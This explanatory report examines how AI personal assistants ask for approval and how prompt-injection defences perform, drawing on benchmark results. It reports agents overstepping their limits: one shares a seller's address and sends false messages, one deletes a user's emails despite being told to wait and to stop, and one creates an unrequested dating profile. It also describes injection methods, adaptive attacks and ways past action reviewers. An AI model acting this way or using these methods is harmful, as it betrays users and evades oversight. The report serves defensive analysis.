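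| Write standing rules | The user says in advance that deposits under $80 are fine | The rules miss a case, or the assistant misapplies them |
| Let an action reviewer decide | A separate program or model checks each action and refers doubtful ones to the user | The reviewer lets some harmful actions through and blocks some harmless ones |
| Allow everything | The assistant finishes the errand alone | Nothing stops a mistake before it takes effect |

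Most products combine several of these. Standing rules are the most flexible, because users can write them for their own circumstances. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests rules for dots, including that a budget limits spending but doesn't authorise a purchase, that approval of one message doesn't extend to later ones, and that a dot shouldn't turn a single request into continuous monitoring. Each of these rules covers a case where an assistant could reasonably read more into an instruction than the user intended.

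However, strict rules can bring back the interruptions. Under the same list, the dot must ask before it submits a form, changes a reservation or makes a purchase, and must get approval for the exact wording and recipients of every message. If it applied those rules literally to the Friday dinner, it would ask the user separately about the booking form, the deposit and the message to the guests. It would have to ask at least once more if the restaurant then moved the table by fifteen minutes.

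### What makes an action risky

A company that wants to ask users only about important actions can usually identify them by checking whether the user can undo the action, what it costs, who receives the result, and what personal data it discloses.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Cost | Recipient | Personal data disclosed | Should the assistant ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Friday's calendar entries | Nothing to undo | None | Nobody new | None | No |
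| Reserve a table with free cancellation | Yes, until the deadline | None | The restaurant | Name and phone number | Usually not |
| Send the guests the time and place | Only with a correction | None | Five friends | Little | Once |
| Pay the deposit | Perhaps not | $60 | The restaurant | Little | Yes |
| Put the host's home address in the booking form | No | None | Strangers | Where she lives | Yes |
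| Delete old emails | For a while, if the service keeps deleted mail | None | Nobody | None | Yes, once for the whole batch |

Whether an action needs approval can change during an errand. A booking that is free to cancel on Tuesday may cost $25 a person to cancel by Friday afternoon, so an assistant that didn't need to ask before making the booking might need to ask before changing it.

The assistant can also use the same tool for harmless and serious actions. For example, it can submit the booking form with or without the home address. Software can easily ask for approval every time the assistant uses a certain tool. Asking only about the dangerous uses is harder, because it requires the same judgement about content that Meta leaves to the Sentinel.

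### What Muse, dots and Gemini Spark ask about

Gemini Spark, like the other two, can ask for approval before it sends email or spends money, but those categories are so broad that they leave a lot to its judgement. For example, email includes both a two-word reply to a friend and a letter of resignation.

Muse requests permission when it starts using a service, and the user can allow an action once or always. Purchases have a stricter check. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that each purchase by a dot requires a face or fingerprint scan, and that Muse works similarly.

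OpenAI says its dots start with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, and also follow the permissions the user has set for ChatGPT's apps. These permissions have up to four levels. ChatGPT can ask before it reads anything, read freely but ask before making changes, approve low-risk actions automatically, or carry out every supported action without asking. Users can choose the last option only for a particular app or connected account, not as the default for the whole account.

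OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending messages, deleting or editing files, changing who can see something, buying things and sharing sensitive personal information. These examples largely match the concerns in the four questions above. A user who allows only low-risk actions may therefore still have to confirm both the deposit and the message to the guests.

Users can add Custom Rules that determine what a dot may do independently, what needs approval and what it may not do at all, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. An action reviewer compares actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) presents this reviewer as a separate check before dots act, so the model that proposes a message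 isn't the only one deciding whether the user has allowed it. Some tasks, such as changing a password, are always left to the user.

Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes an approval screen for ChatGPT Wallet purchases that shows the items, the total and the chosen card. This is a good approval prompt because it shows users the facts they need when they are deciding. The face or fingerprint scan also takes more effort than tapping "OK", though people who unlock their phones with a face scan dozens of times a day may soon approve purchases without thinking too.

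The Wallet doesn't cover every purchase. Tom's Guide says a dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shopping sites, and recommends one spending rule for all payment methods. A user who has seen the fingerprint check might otherwise assume it protects everything she buys.

### Matt Robb's keyboard

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the sale as an experiment. Within a day, a buyer he didn't know was outside his house late at night. According to the Associated Press story on KSL, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and given him Robb's home address, all without Robb's knowledge. When the man arrived, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, which Robb didn't know about either.

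His posts about the incident spread widely, and Meta executive David Singleton got involved. Robb then explained that he had given Muse permission after all. When he first asked it to handle the listing, Muse prepared a template for replying to buyers that included his pickup address, and asked whether it could proceed. He chose "allow always" rather than "allow one time". According to Engadget, Muse then sent the message to "everyone that gave me an offer".

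The permission therefore let Muse reuse the template, including the address, with future buyers. Robb thought he was letting Muse work on Marketplace and expected it to check with him before disclosing his address or accepting an offer. Both interpretations of "always" are reasonable. A person helping a friend sell a keyboard would probably understand that permission to answer buyers doesn't extend to sending them to the house at night.

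Another prompt naming the buyer, price, address and pickup time would very likely have prevented this, because Robb would have seen at once that he hadn't agreed to the visit. Muse could have asked only once per sale, after answering the buyer's questions and agreeing a provisional price. But a buyer who has to wait three hours for an address may buy someone else's keyboard.

An offer of "allow always" should therefore specify what can change from one use to the next. Robb could safely have allowed Muse to keep telling buyers about the keyboard's condition, because that answer is the same for everyone. But whether to give out his address depended on who was asking and when they wanted to come. OpenAI doesn't offer its "Always allow" option for actions that need additional safety review. It gives sharing identity information as one example of an action that may need such review, but that doesn't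 establish that a dot would have stopped before giving out Robb's address.

Approval prompts wouldn't have prevented every problem. Muse's message "Yep, I'm here!" was false, but a user who had approved the pickup might well have let Muse handle the messages on the doorstep. For another item, Muse seemed to suggest that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error. Robb had already given a clear rule, so asking him to approve it again would have added nothing. Ordinary software could have compared the offer with his minimum and stopped the message.

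Robb made up with the buyer and disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He said he might reconnect it once Meta had improved it.

### A deleted inbox and a dating profile

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote on X that she had told OpenClaw to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one OpenClaw started deleting emails without asking. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

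Yue said her real inbox was too large for the model's context, so OpenClaw condensed the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait. Her approval requirement had depended on that instruction staying in the model's context.

An approval prompt enforced by software would have prevented the deletion, because the program would have blocked it without her recorded approval, whatever the model remembered. The prompt should cover a batch of emails and list them for her to scan, because she might have switched the prompts off if OpenClaw had asked about each of several hundred emails. Moving the emails to a folder for thirty days before deleting them would also have helped, without requiring her attention beforehand.

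The case also shows that the rules Tom's Guide recommends, such as "draft my emails, but don't send them", are only as dependable as the part of the product that applies them. OpenAI says it tests and strengthens the safety checks that help dots draft an email and wait for approval before sending it. A user who needs certainty can connect her email without giving the assistant permission to send, if the service offers that choice.

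Jack Luo, the student whose OpenClaw assistant created a dating profile for him, hadn't set any such rule. He had told it to explore and connect to platforms for AI agents, and it joined MoltMatch, where agents create dating profiles and talk to one another for their owners. Luo said the profile didn't represent him authentically.

Asking Luo before opening an account in his name would probably have prevented this, and such prompts would rarely interrupt users, since few people open new accounts every day. The prompt would have had to mention the dating profile. If Luo had seen only "Connect to another agent platform?", he might have accepted, because that was what he had asked for. The owner's approval also can't protect other people. The news agency AFP found a MoltMatch profile that used a Malaysian model's photos without her consent, and a prompt would have gone only to the profile's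 owner.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Some of the best data on approval fatigue comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

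A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading approval requests. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly careful user will accept 99.9% of them. To measure attention, a test has to include a request that the user should refuse.

Anthropic had a research company test whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment, without knowing what the study was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after at least 50 other prompts.

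The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the 17% is just as important because it shows that even testers who had seen few prompts usually accepted the dangerous command. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem. Some testers may not have understood the command. Others may have cared less because the project wasn't theirs, so a programmer with her own files at stake might do better.

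Real users also avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips checks. If an assistant asks for approval of everything, many users may therefore end up allowing everything, which is roughly what Robb did by clicking "allow always".

People pay more attention to some questions than others. When Claude presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. This suggests that they read plans, but not that they would catch 39% of dangers, since many of them probably just wanted a different approach. For the dinner, a single screen could show the restaurant, the time, the $60 deposit and the message to the guests. The user could approve everything at once, and the assistant would need to ask again only if something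 on that screen changed.

### Letting another model review the actions

Anthropic's alternative to prompts is auto mode, in which an action reviewer decides most cases. It works roughly like this:

1. The software lets actions through without review if they can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also lets Claude edit files within the project, where the programmer can inspect and reverse the changes.
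2. A model called a classifier checks the remaining actions. It gives a quick yes or no, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the quick check blocks an action, the classifier looks at it again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

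The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions Claude is about to take, but not Claude's explanations or the content Claude has read. Claude therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and text hidden on a web page can't reach it directly. If a restaurant's page tricked an assistant into sending the user's address, this kind of reviewer would see only that the user had asked for a table and that the assistant was about to submit a form containing a home address, and it could object on that basis.

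This design has a disadvantage for a personal assistant, which legitimately gets many of its details from other people. Suppose the guests agree on 7:30 in the group chat. A reviewer that can't see the chat can't determine whether the time came from them or the assistant made it up. Anthropic accepts the same weakness in coding, where the reviewer can't determine how Claude got the name of a job it tries to cancel.

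The second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

For a user whose assistant takes 40 actions a day that need review, the first rate would mean about three false alarms a day, and the second about one every six days. Anthropic evidently decided that having fewer false alarms was worth missing more of the unwanted actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so by the usual statistical methods the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

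In most of the misses, as in Robb's case, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. It might treat "clean up" as permission to delete, or approval of one action as approval of the next. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

In the study with planted commands, the reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, far more than the human testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers had accepted and missed only six that they had stopped. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have brought back all the interruptions that auto mode removes. This comparison depends on how inattentive these testers were, and an alert user who knew the project would catch more of the commands the reviewer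 missed.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour auto mode, since it lets customers leave Claude working for hours.

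In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and small-team plans, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. In an earlier article, it acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

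### Programmers and other users

These figures may not carry over to people who use Muse or dots. A programmer sees technical commands, sometimes long ones, while a dinner host sees a message to her friends or a charge of $60. She can probably judge these requests more easily, and she gets fewer of them. But she may be reading in the middle of a conversation, on a phone that shows only the first line of a long message.

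The harms also differ. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so many of their mistakes are easy to reverse, but nobody can take back an address once a buyer has seen it. Often only the user knows the facts that make a personal action harmful. A reviewer can recognise a command that deletes a database without knowing the programmer, but it can't detect that two dinner guests have just separated and shouldn't get the same invitation. For such cases a prompt that the user reads may be better than any reviewer, even if she would be worse at spotting a dangerous command.

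### When fewer prompts are safer

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the number of prompts and the user's attention interact. If an assistant takes 40 actions a day that could need approval, and one in 1,000 would cause harm, it takes 14,600 such actions a year, of which 14.6 would cause harm.

The company could ask the user about all 40 actions, or about only the six riskiest each day, chosen with the four questions above. Suppose those six include 70% of the harmful actions.

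| What the user reviews | Share she catches of the harmful actions she reviews | Prompts a year | Harmful actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | 14.6 |
| All 40, and she stays attentive | 80% | 14,600 | 2.9 |
| All 40, but she gets tired of the prompts | 40% | 14,600 | 8.8 |
| The riskiest six, attentively | 80% | 2,190 | 6.4 |
| The riskiest six, no more attentively than before | 40% | 2,190 | 10.5 |

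If she gets tired, asking less often is both faster and safer. At ten seconds a prompt, she spends about 6 hours a year on approvals instead of 41, and 6.4 harmful actions get through instead of 8.8. The assistant also spends less time waiting for her.

Showing her six prompts is safer only if she reads them more carefully than she would read forty. If she could stay attentive throughout, reviewing everything would be much safer, with only 2.9 harmful actions left. Reviewing everything is also safer if she catches 40% either way, because showing her only six prompts hides some harmful actions without making her more attentive. Six prompts are safer when the share of all harmful actions they include, multiplied by the share of those she catches, exceeds the share she would catch if she saw everything. Here that is 70% × 80%, or 56%, against 40%.

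The choice of actions also matters. If the six prompts covered less than half of the harmful actions, the tired user with forty prompts would catch more of them. A company that chose actions by tool, and so missed messages like the one with Robb's address, could easily cover less than half.

Anthropic's study suggests that an 80% catch rate may be far too optimistic. If the user caught 17% of the harmful actions among six prompts and 5% among forty, 12.9 harmful actions would get through with six prompts and 13.9 with forty. Using six prompts instead of forty would still save her about 35 hours a year but would prevent only one more harmful action. At those catch rates, the company would gain more by writing clearer prompts or making actions reversible than by changing how often the assistant asks for approval.

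An action reviewer could check the 34 actions a day that the user no longer sees. If it caught 80% of the harmful ones, and the user caught 80% of the harmful ones among the six she still sees, 2.9 harmful actions would remain. That is the same total as for the tireless user in the second row, with about a seventh of the prompts. The reviewer would also block a harmless action perhaps once a week, at the false-alarm rate Anthropic reports.

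The calculation counts every harmful action equally, although their severity can vary greatly. In the fourth row, the user never had a chance to review 4.4 of the remaining harmful actions. Most people would accept these to save 35 hours if they were awkwardly worded messages or tables booked for the wrong time. But if one of them sends a stranger to the user's door, the company should have asked for the user's approval first.

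## Testing resistance to attack and what each defence costs

Approval prompts and action reviewers can stop a harmful action after an assistant has gone wrong. A company also needs to know how often outside text will fool the assistant, and how much useful work it would lose by reducing these failures. Testers measure both by giving the assistant realistic errands and planting attacks in some of them.

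### Usefulness and security in the same test

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures three things. Utility without attack is the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completes when nobody interferes. Utility under attack is the share it completes when someone has planted hostile text in what it reads. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the assistant do what the attacker wanted.

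Suppose testers stage the Friday dinner 100 times without interference, and the assistant books correctly 80 times. They then stage it 100 more times with hidden text on the restaurant's page asking for the host's home address. This time the assistant books correctly 70 times and discloses the address 10 times. It can do both in the same run, so a correct booking doesn't prove that the attack failed.

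Many researchers use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an assistant works with simulated accounts. Ma and colleagues took 57 of its tasks, covering banking, travel and the workplace chat service Slack, and paired them with attacks to make 389 cases. The table gives their results for GPT-4o-mini, an old, easily fooled OpenAI model, against a fixed attack. PIGuard and DataFilter screen what the assistant reads, and Progent restricts which tools it may use. The last row is hypothetical.

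| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 42.4% | 58.6% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 30.6% | 0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 53.2% | 12.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 47.6% | 8.2% |
| Refusing every request | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An assistant that refuses every request would get a top score on a test that measures only security, and some real defences leave assistants able to do little more than that. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, a filter called ProtectAI reduced the number of tasks GPT-4o-mini could complete from 28 out of 60 to one. Even with the filter, attackers who could revise their text succeeded in 19% of cases.

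A model can also appear secure because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's office tasks because the models completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of the cases.

Measuring utility under attack shows when a defence makes the assistant more useful. DataFilter lowered GPT-4o-mini's utility by about two percentage points in normal use but raised it by eleven under attack, because an assistant diverted by an attacker often fails to finish the user's task.

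### Training the model

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act on the text, the model or what the assistant is allowed to do. In defences that act on the model, developers train it to give the user's request priority over instructions in web pages, emails and other outside content.

Training a model against injections is the least intrusive defence for the user, since it adds no prompts and deletes nothing from what the assistant reads. It also doesn't have to make the model less useful. Without any added defence, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70.2% of the AgentDojo tasks, and 0.3% of the fixed attacks on it succeeded. GPT-4o-mini completed slightly fewer tasks, and more than half of the attacks on it succeeded. The two models differ in many ways, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from training against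 injections.

When a newly worded attack defeats a model trained to resist attacks, its developers have to retrain and retest it, which can delay a release. An OpenClaw owner who switches to a cheaper model may also lose much of this protection without noticing, because the protection comes from the model, not from OpenClaw.

### Screening what the assistant reads

A classifier can check outside content before it reaches the main model. Software using PIGuard, ProtectAI or Meta's PromptGuard splits each email or web page into sentences, scores them and deletes those that look like injections. DataFilter is instead a language model that receives the user's request along with the content and returns the content with any planted instruction removed.

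Companies can add a classifier without retraining the main model, so this is a fairly quick defence to release. But PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced utility on AgentDojo by between a quarter and a half on every model, because they also deleted text the assistant needed. Harmless pages are full of instructions. A restaurant's page might ask guests to call ahead about allergies or reply to confirm, and a filter that removes those sentences could spoil the booking. PromptGuard avoided most of this loss but did little good, lowering GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate only from 58.6% to 54.2%. (These results are for a filter that Meta released publicly, and don't measure the classifiers inside Muse.)

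Ma and colleagues trace how one attack got past PIGuard. A user asks the assistant to pay a bill. In the fixed version of the attack, the bill contains a message telling the "AI assistant" to send money elsewhere first, and PIGuard deletes almost all of that message. In the rewritten version, the attacker's text looks like the rest of the bill. It lists a verification fee of 0.01, gives an account number and states that the payment destination has changed, but no sentence reads like an order to a computer. PIGuard lets the text through, and the assistant pays the attacker and tells the user the bill is paid.

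### When the attacker can adapt

Anyone can download the fixed attack in that example with the benchmark. Developers can therefore tune a defence until it stops exactly those words, but a real attacker can try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how much it matters to test defences against attacks that adapt to them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The developers of most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used automated methods that try an attack on the defended system and use the result to improve the next one. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

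Two of the defences rely on wording alone. Spotlighting puts markers around outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive attack. Attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. In a smaller comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

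Many of the winning attacks were simple. One presented the malicious step as something the system required before it could do the user's task.

Given these rates, a company can't rely on a low score against a published list of attacks. But the rates don't mean that 95% of hostile emails will work. The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, told them how confident the filter had been. The rates also count what the attackers achieved after many revisions, and some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks rather than injections.

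Ma and colleagues tested an attacker that needed far fewer resources. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite each injection six times, and its only feedback was how often each version worked. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% and against DataFilter from 12.6% to 33.4%. When PIGuard protected Claude Haiku 4.5, only 0.8% of attacks succeeded, so the model behind the filter made a large difference.

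### How CaMeL would arrange the dinner

Nasr and colleagues didn't test designs that restrict what the assistant can do after it reads hostile text. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It fixes the sequence of actions before the assistant reads any outside text, rather than trying to recognise attacks.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find out from the group chat when everyone can come on Friday, check her calendar, book a table for six, pay a deposit of up to $80 and tell the group. CaMeL would handle the errand roughly like this:

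1. One model, called the privileged model, receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the chat and the calendar, works out a time, searches for a table, books it, pays and posts the details.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the group chat. The messages don't go to the privileged model.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the messages and extracts what the program needs, such as "7:00 pm". It can't use any tools, so if a message tells it to send someone the user's address, it has no way to do so.
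4. The software records where each piece of information came from. The time came from the chat, the restaurant's name from a web page and the $80 limit from the user.
5. Before each action, the software checks those origins against written policies. A policy might let a time from the chat go into the booking form but keep calendar entries out of it, and might allow payment only to an account supplied by the booking service. The software blocks any action that breaks a policy.
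6. If every check passes, the program books the table, pays the deposit and writes to the group that the user named.

An attacker can still give the quarantined model false information. A web page can describe a bad restaurant as excellent, and a guest can give the wrong time. But neither can add a step to the program, such as forwarding an email.

Ma and colleagues compared CaMeL with undefended assistants on the AgentDojo tasks, using their adaptive attack:

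| Model | Utility without attack, undefended | Utility without attack, CaMeL | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

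CaMeL was the most secure defence tested, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. Whether the added security justifies the lost utility depends on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL eliminated a serious problem. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut an already low attack success rate by about one percentage point and utility by almost 30 points. A company that expects far more determined attackers than those in this test might still choose CaMeL, because its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the wording of an attack.

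How much CaMeL reduces performance also depends on the type of task. On the travel tasks, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did just as well with CaMeL as without it. On the Slack tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 95% to 43% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 95% to 24%. Most of the travel requests state exactly what the user wants, while all the Slack requests leave something for the assistant to find out from messages or web pages. This probably explains much of the difference, since a program written in advance has to be based on more guesses when the request is vague.

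### Errands that can't be planned in advance

Some requests don't even specify the action. One of Ma and colleagues' examples asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The privileged model can't write a useful program without the contents of the list, which CaMeL prevents it from reading. "Sort out whatever we agreed in the chat" would cause the same problem.

AgentDyn includes many tasks of this sort, involving software projects, shopping and daily life. It reports that CaMeL scored zero for both utility and attack success rate on these tasks with every model. Ma and colleagues didn't repeat the test because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools. The zeros may therefore partly reflect missing policies. But writing those policies is a lot of work for a product like dots, which connects to thousands of apps.

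Other designs are more flexible. Progent derives a set of permitted tool uses from the request and can update it as the assistant works. DRIFT plans a sequence of steps and checks each new action against that plan. ROPE lets the assistant choose its actions but blocks sensitive details, such as a payee's account number, that come from untrusted content rather than the user. According to *CARI* (2026), Microsoft's FIDES attaches security labels to data and enforces rules about where it may go.

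AgentDyn's 20 daily-life tasks are the closest in these tests to what people ask of a personal assistant. Each cell below gives the result for GPT-4o-mini first and Gemini 2.5 Flash second, with an adaptive attacker:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% / 60% | 90.5% / 82% |
| DataFilter | 45% / 60% | 66.5% / 64.5% |
| PIGuard | 5% / 5% | 19% / 20.5% |
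| Progent | 5% / 0% | 28.5% / 9.5% |
| DRIFT | 10% / 20% | 16.5% / 14.5% |
| ROPE | 35% / 40% | 4% / 0% |

ROPE offers by far the best combination of security and utility here. Four of its five authors also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent test would be more convincing. There are only 20 tasks, so a five-point difference in utility amounts to one task. Progent reduced utility only slightly on AgentDojo but was almost unusable on these errands, so a company can't assume that a defence will preserve as much utility in its own product as it did on a benchmark.

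If the account number for the deposit appeared only on the restaurant's page, ROPE would block the payment until the user supplied the number herself or the company trusted the booking service. Progent and DRIFT also slow the assistant down, because both call a second model while it works.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that a defence can improve both security and task completion. Its developers ran 2,000 attack cases on each of five models, and none succeeded. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the assistant completed 83.6% of its tasks, compared with 13.8% without the defence. Most of that gain probably comes from preventing attacks from interrupting the user's work, so it is little guide to how SecureClaw affects performance when there is no attack. The developers also ran the test themselves, on an existing collection of attacks, so the result needs the same caution as the near-zero attack success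 rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned.

### Tests of OpenClaw and its relatives

OpenClaw's users can choose the model, so researchers can compare models within the same assistant. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested six models with OpenClaw's built-in protections. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, blocking 83% of malicious commands, while the weakest model blocked about 17%.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) also varied the software around the model in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*. The team, from Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom, ran 205 fixed attack cases on OpenClaw and five products based on it. When OpenClaw used the model Kimi K2.5, 8% of attempts to make it spread to other computers on the network succeeded. The rate was 67% for KimiClaw, a cloud service that uses the same model. The team attributes the difference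 to the way KimiClaw connects tools and continues through many steps without stopping. People may also want an assistant like KimiClaw for these same features.

The most successful attacks used requests that could have been innocent. Attempts to get the assistants to explore the computer and its network succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, because an administrator might make the same request. Blocking all such requests would stop some legitimate work. The rate for each category is rough, since the test has only about 16 cases per category on average (205 cases in 13 categories). All the cases are attacks, so the test doesn't measure which legitimate tasks a safer assistant would fail to do.

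Testing an assistant in a single conversation can also miss attacks that build up over time. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment on a live OpenClaw installation in which the attack success rate rose from 24.6% to between 64% and 74% after researchers tampered with the assistant's skills, stored identity or memory. In another study they cite, planting a backdoor in the assistant's workspace over several steps worked 95.5% of the time, even with models that resisted injections in a single message.

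*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of added protections for OpenClaw. ClawKeeper puts safety rules into the model's context, adds checks to the program and runs a second agent, the Watcher, which can make the first one stop and ask the user. In the developers' own test of 140 fixed cases, it blocked 85% to 90% of the cases in each category, while rival tools blocked 45% to 70% of those they covered. Each category had only 20 cases, so a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%.

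Running the Watcher on the user's computer takes about as much computing power as running a second OpenClaw. Running it in the cloud avoids that load but requires sending the assistant's conversations and tool use to another server.

Wizwand's May 2026 leaderboard for the LivePI benchmark, *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, lists overall attack success rates from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For attacks through group chats, it lists 100% for all five models. The group chat figure comes from just 15 cases, and the leaderboard doesn't show how the attackers chose their wording, but the result is still worrying for users who want an assistant to read their group chats.

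### What the model makers publish

Model makers report their own tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026, compares several companies' models on a benchmark of indirect injections. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

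| Model | Company | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Anthropic helped build the test and its own models scored best, so independent confirmation would be useful. The attacks come from a fixed collection, so the test doesn't measure what an attacker could do after studying a particular model. The table also compares models rather than finished products. Muse puts classifiers and the Sentinel around Muse Spark, and these could stop some attacks that fool the model, but we can't tell from the test how many.

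In a separate test of browser use in Anthropic's own software, Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A model with a 2% chance of failing each scenario would still get a perfect score about 7% of the time.

OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models itself. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained for this work, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks. Dots use the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that new training made Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, but jailbreaks are different from injections, so this doesn't establish how well a dot will resist injections in emails.

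### Do more capable models resist better?

There is good reason to expect that they would, because an assistant with a better grasp of how restaurants work can recognise that a table reservation doesn't require next week's appointments. Newer models have also done better in several comparisons. Opus 5's rate was less than half of Opus 4.8's, and in Ma and colleagues' test the fixed attack succeeded in 6.9% of cases against an undefended GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4o-mini.

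A model's ability to complete tasks is a poor guide to its security. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed more of the AgentDojo tasks than any other undefended model, yet 22.6% of the fixed attacks on it succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed far fewer tasks, and almost none of the attacks on it succeeded. Even within one model family, the order of resistance can change with the test. Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, was the most resistant of the family on Anthropic's benchmark but the least resistant in OpenAI's indirect tests, at 3.77%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

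Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that capability might make an assistant less safe. In OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5's flexibility in interpreting requests made it more willing to carry out harmful ones that looked like debugging or permission checks. It sent data out in 20% of those tests, compared with none for GPT-5.4-mini. A capable model can also do more damage once someone has fooled it.

On balance, newer models seem to resist prompt injections better, but probably because their makers have trained them to, not simply because they are smarter. A company that switches to a more capable model should therefore repeat its security tests, even if the new model is better at everything users notice.

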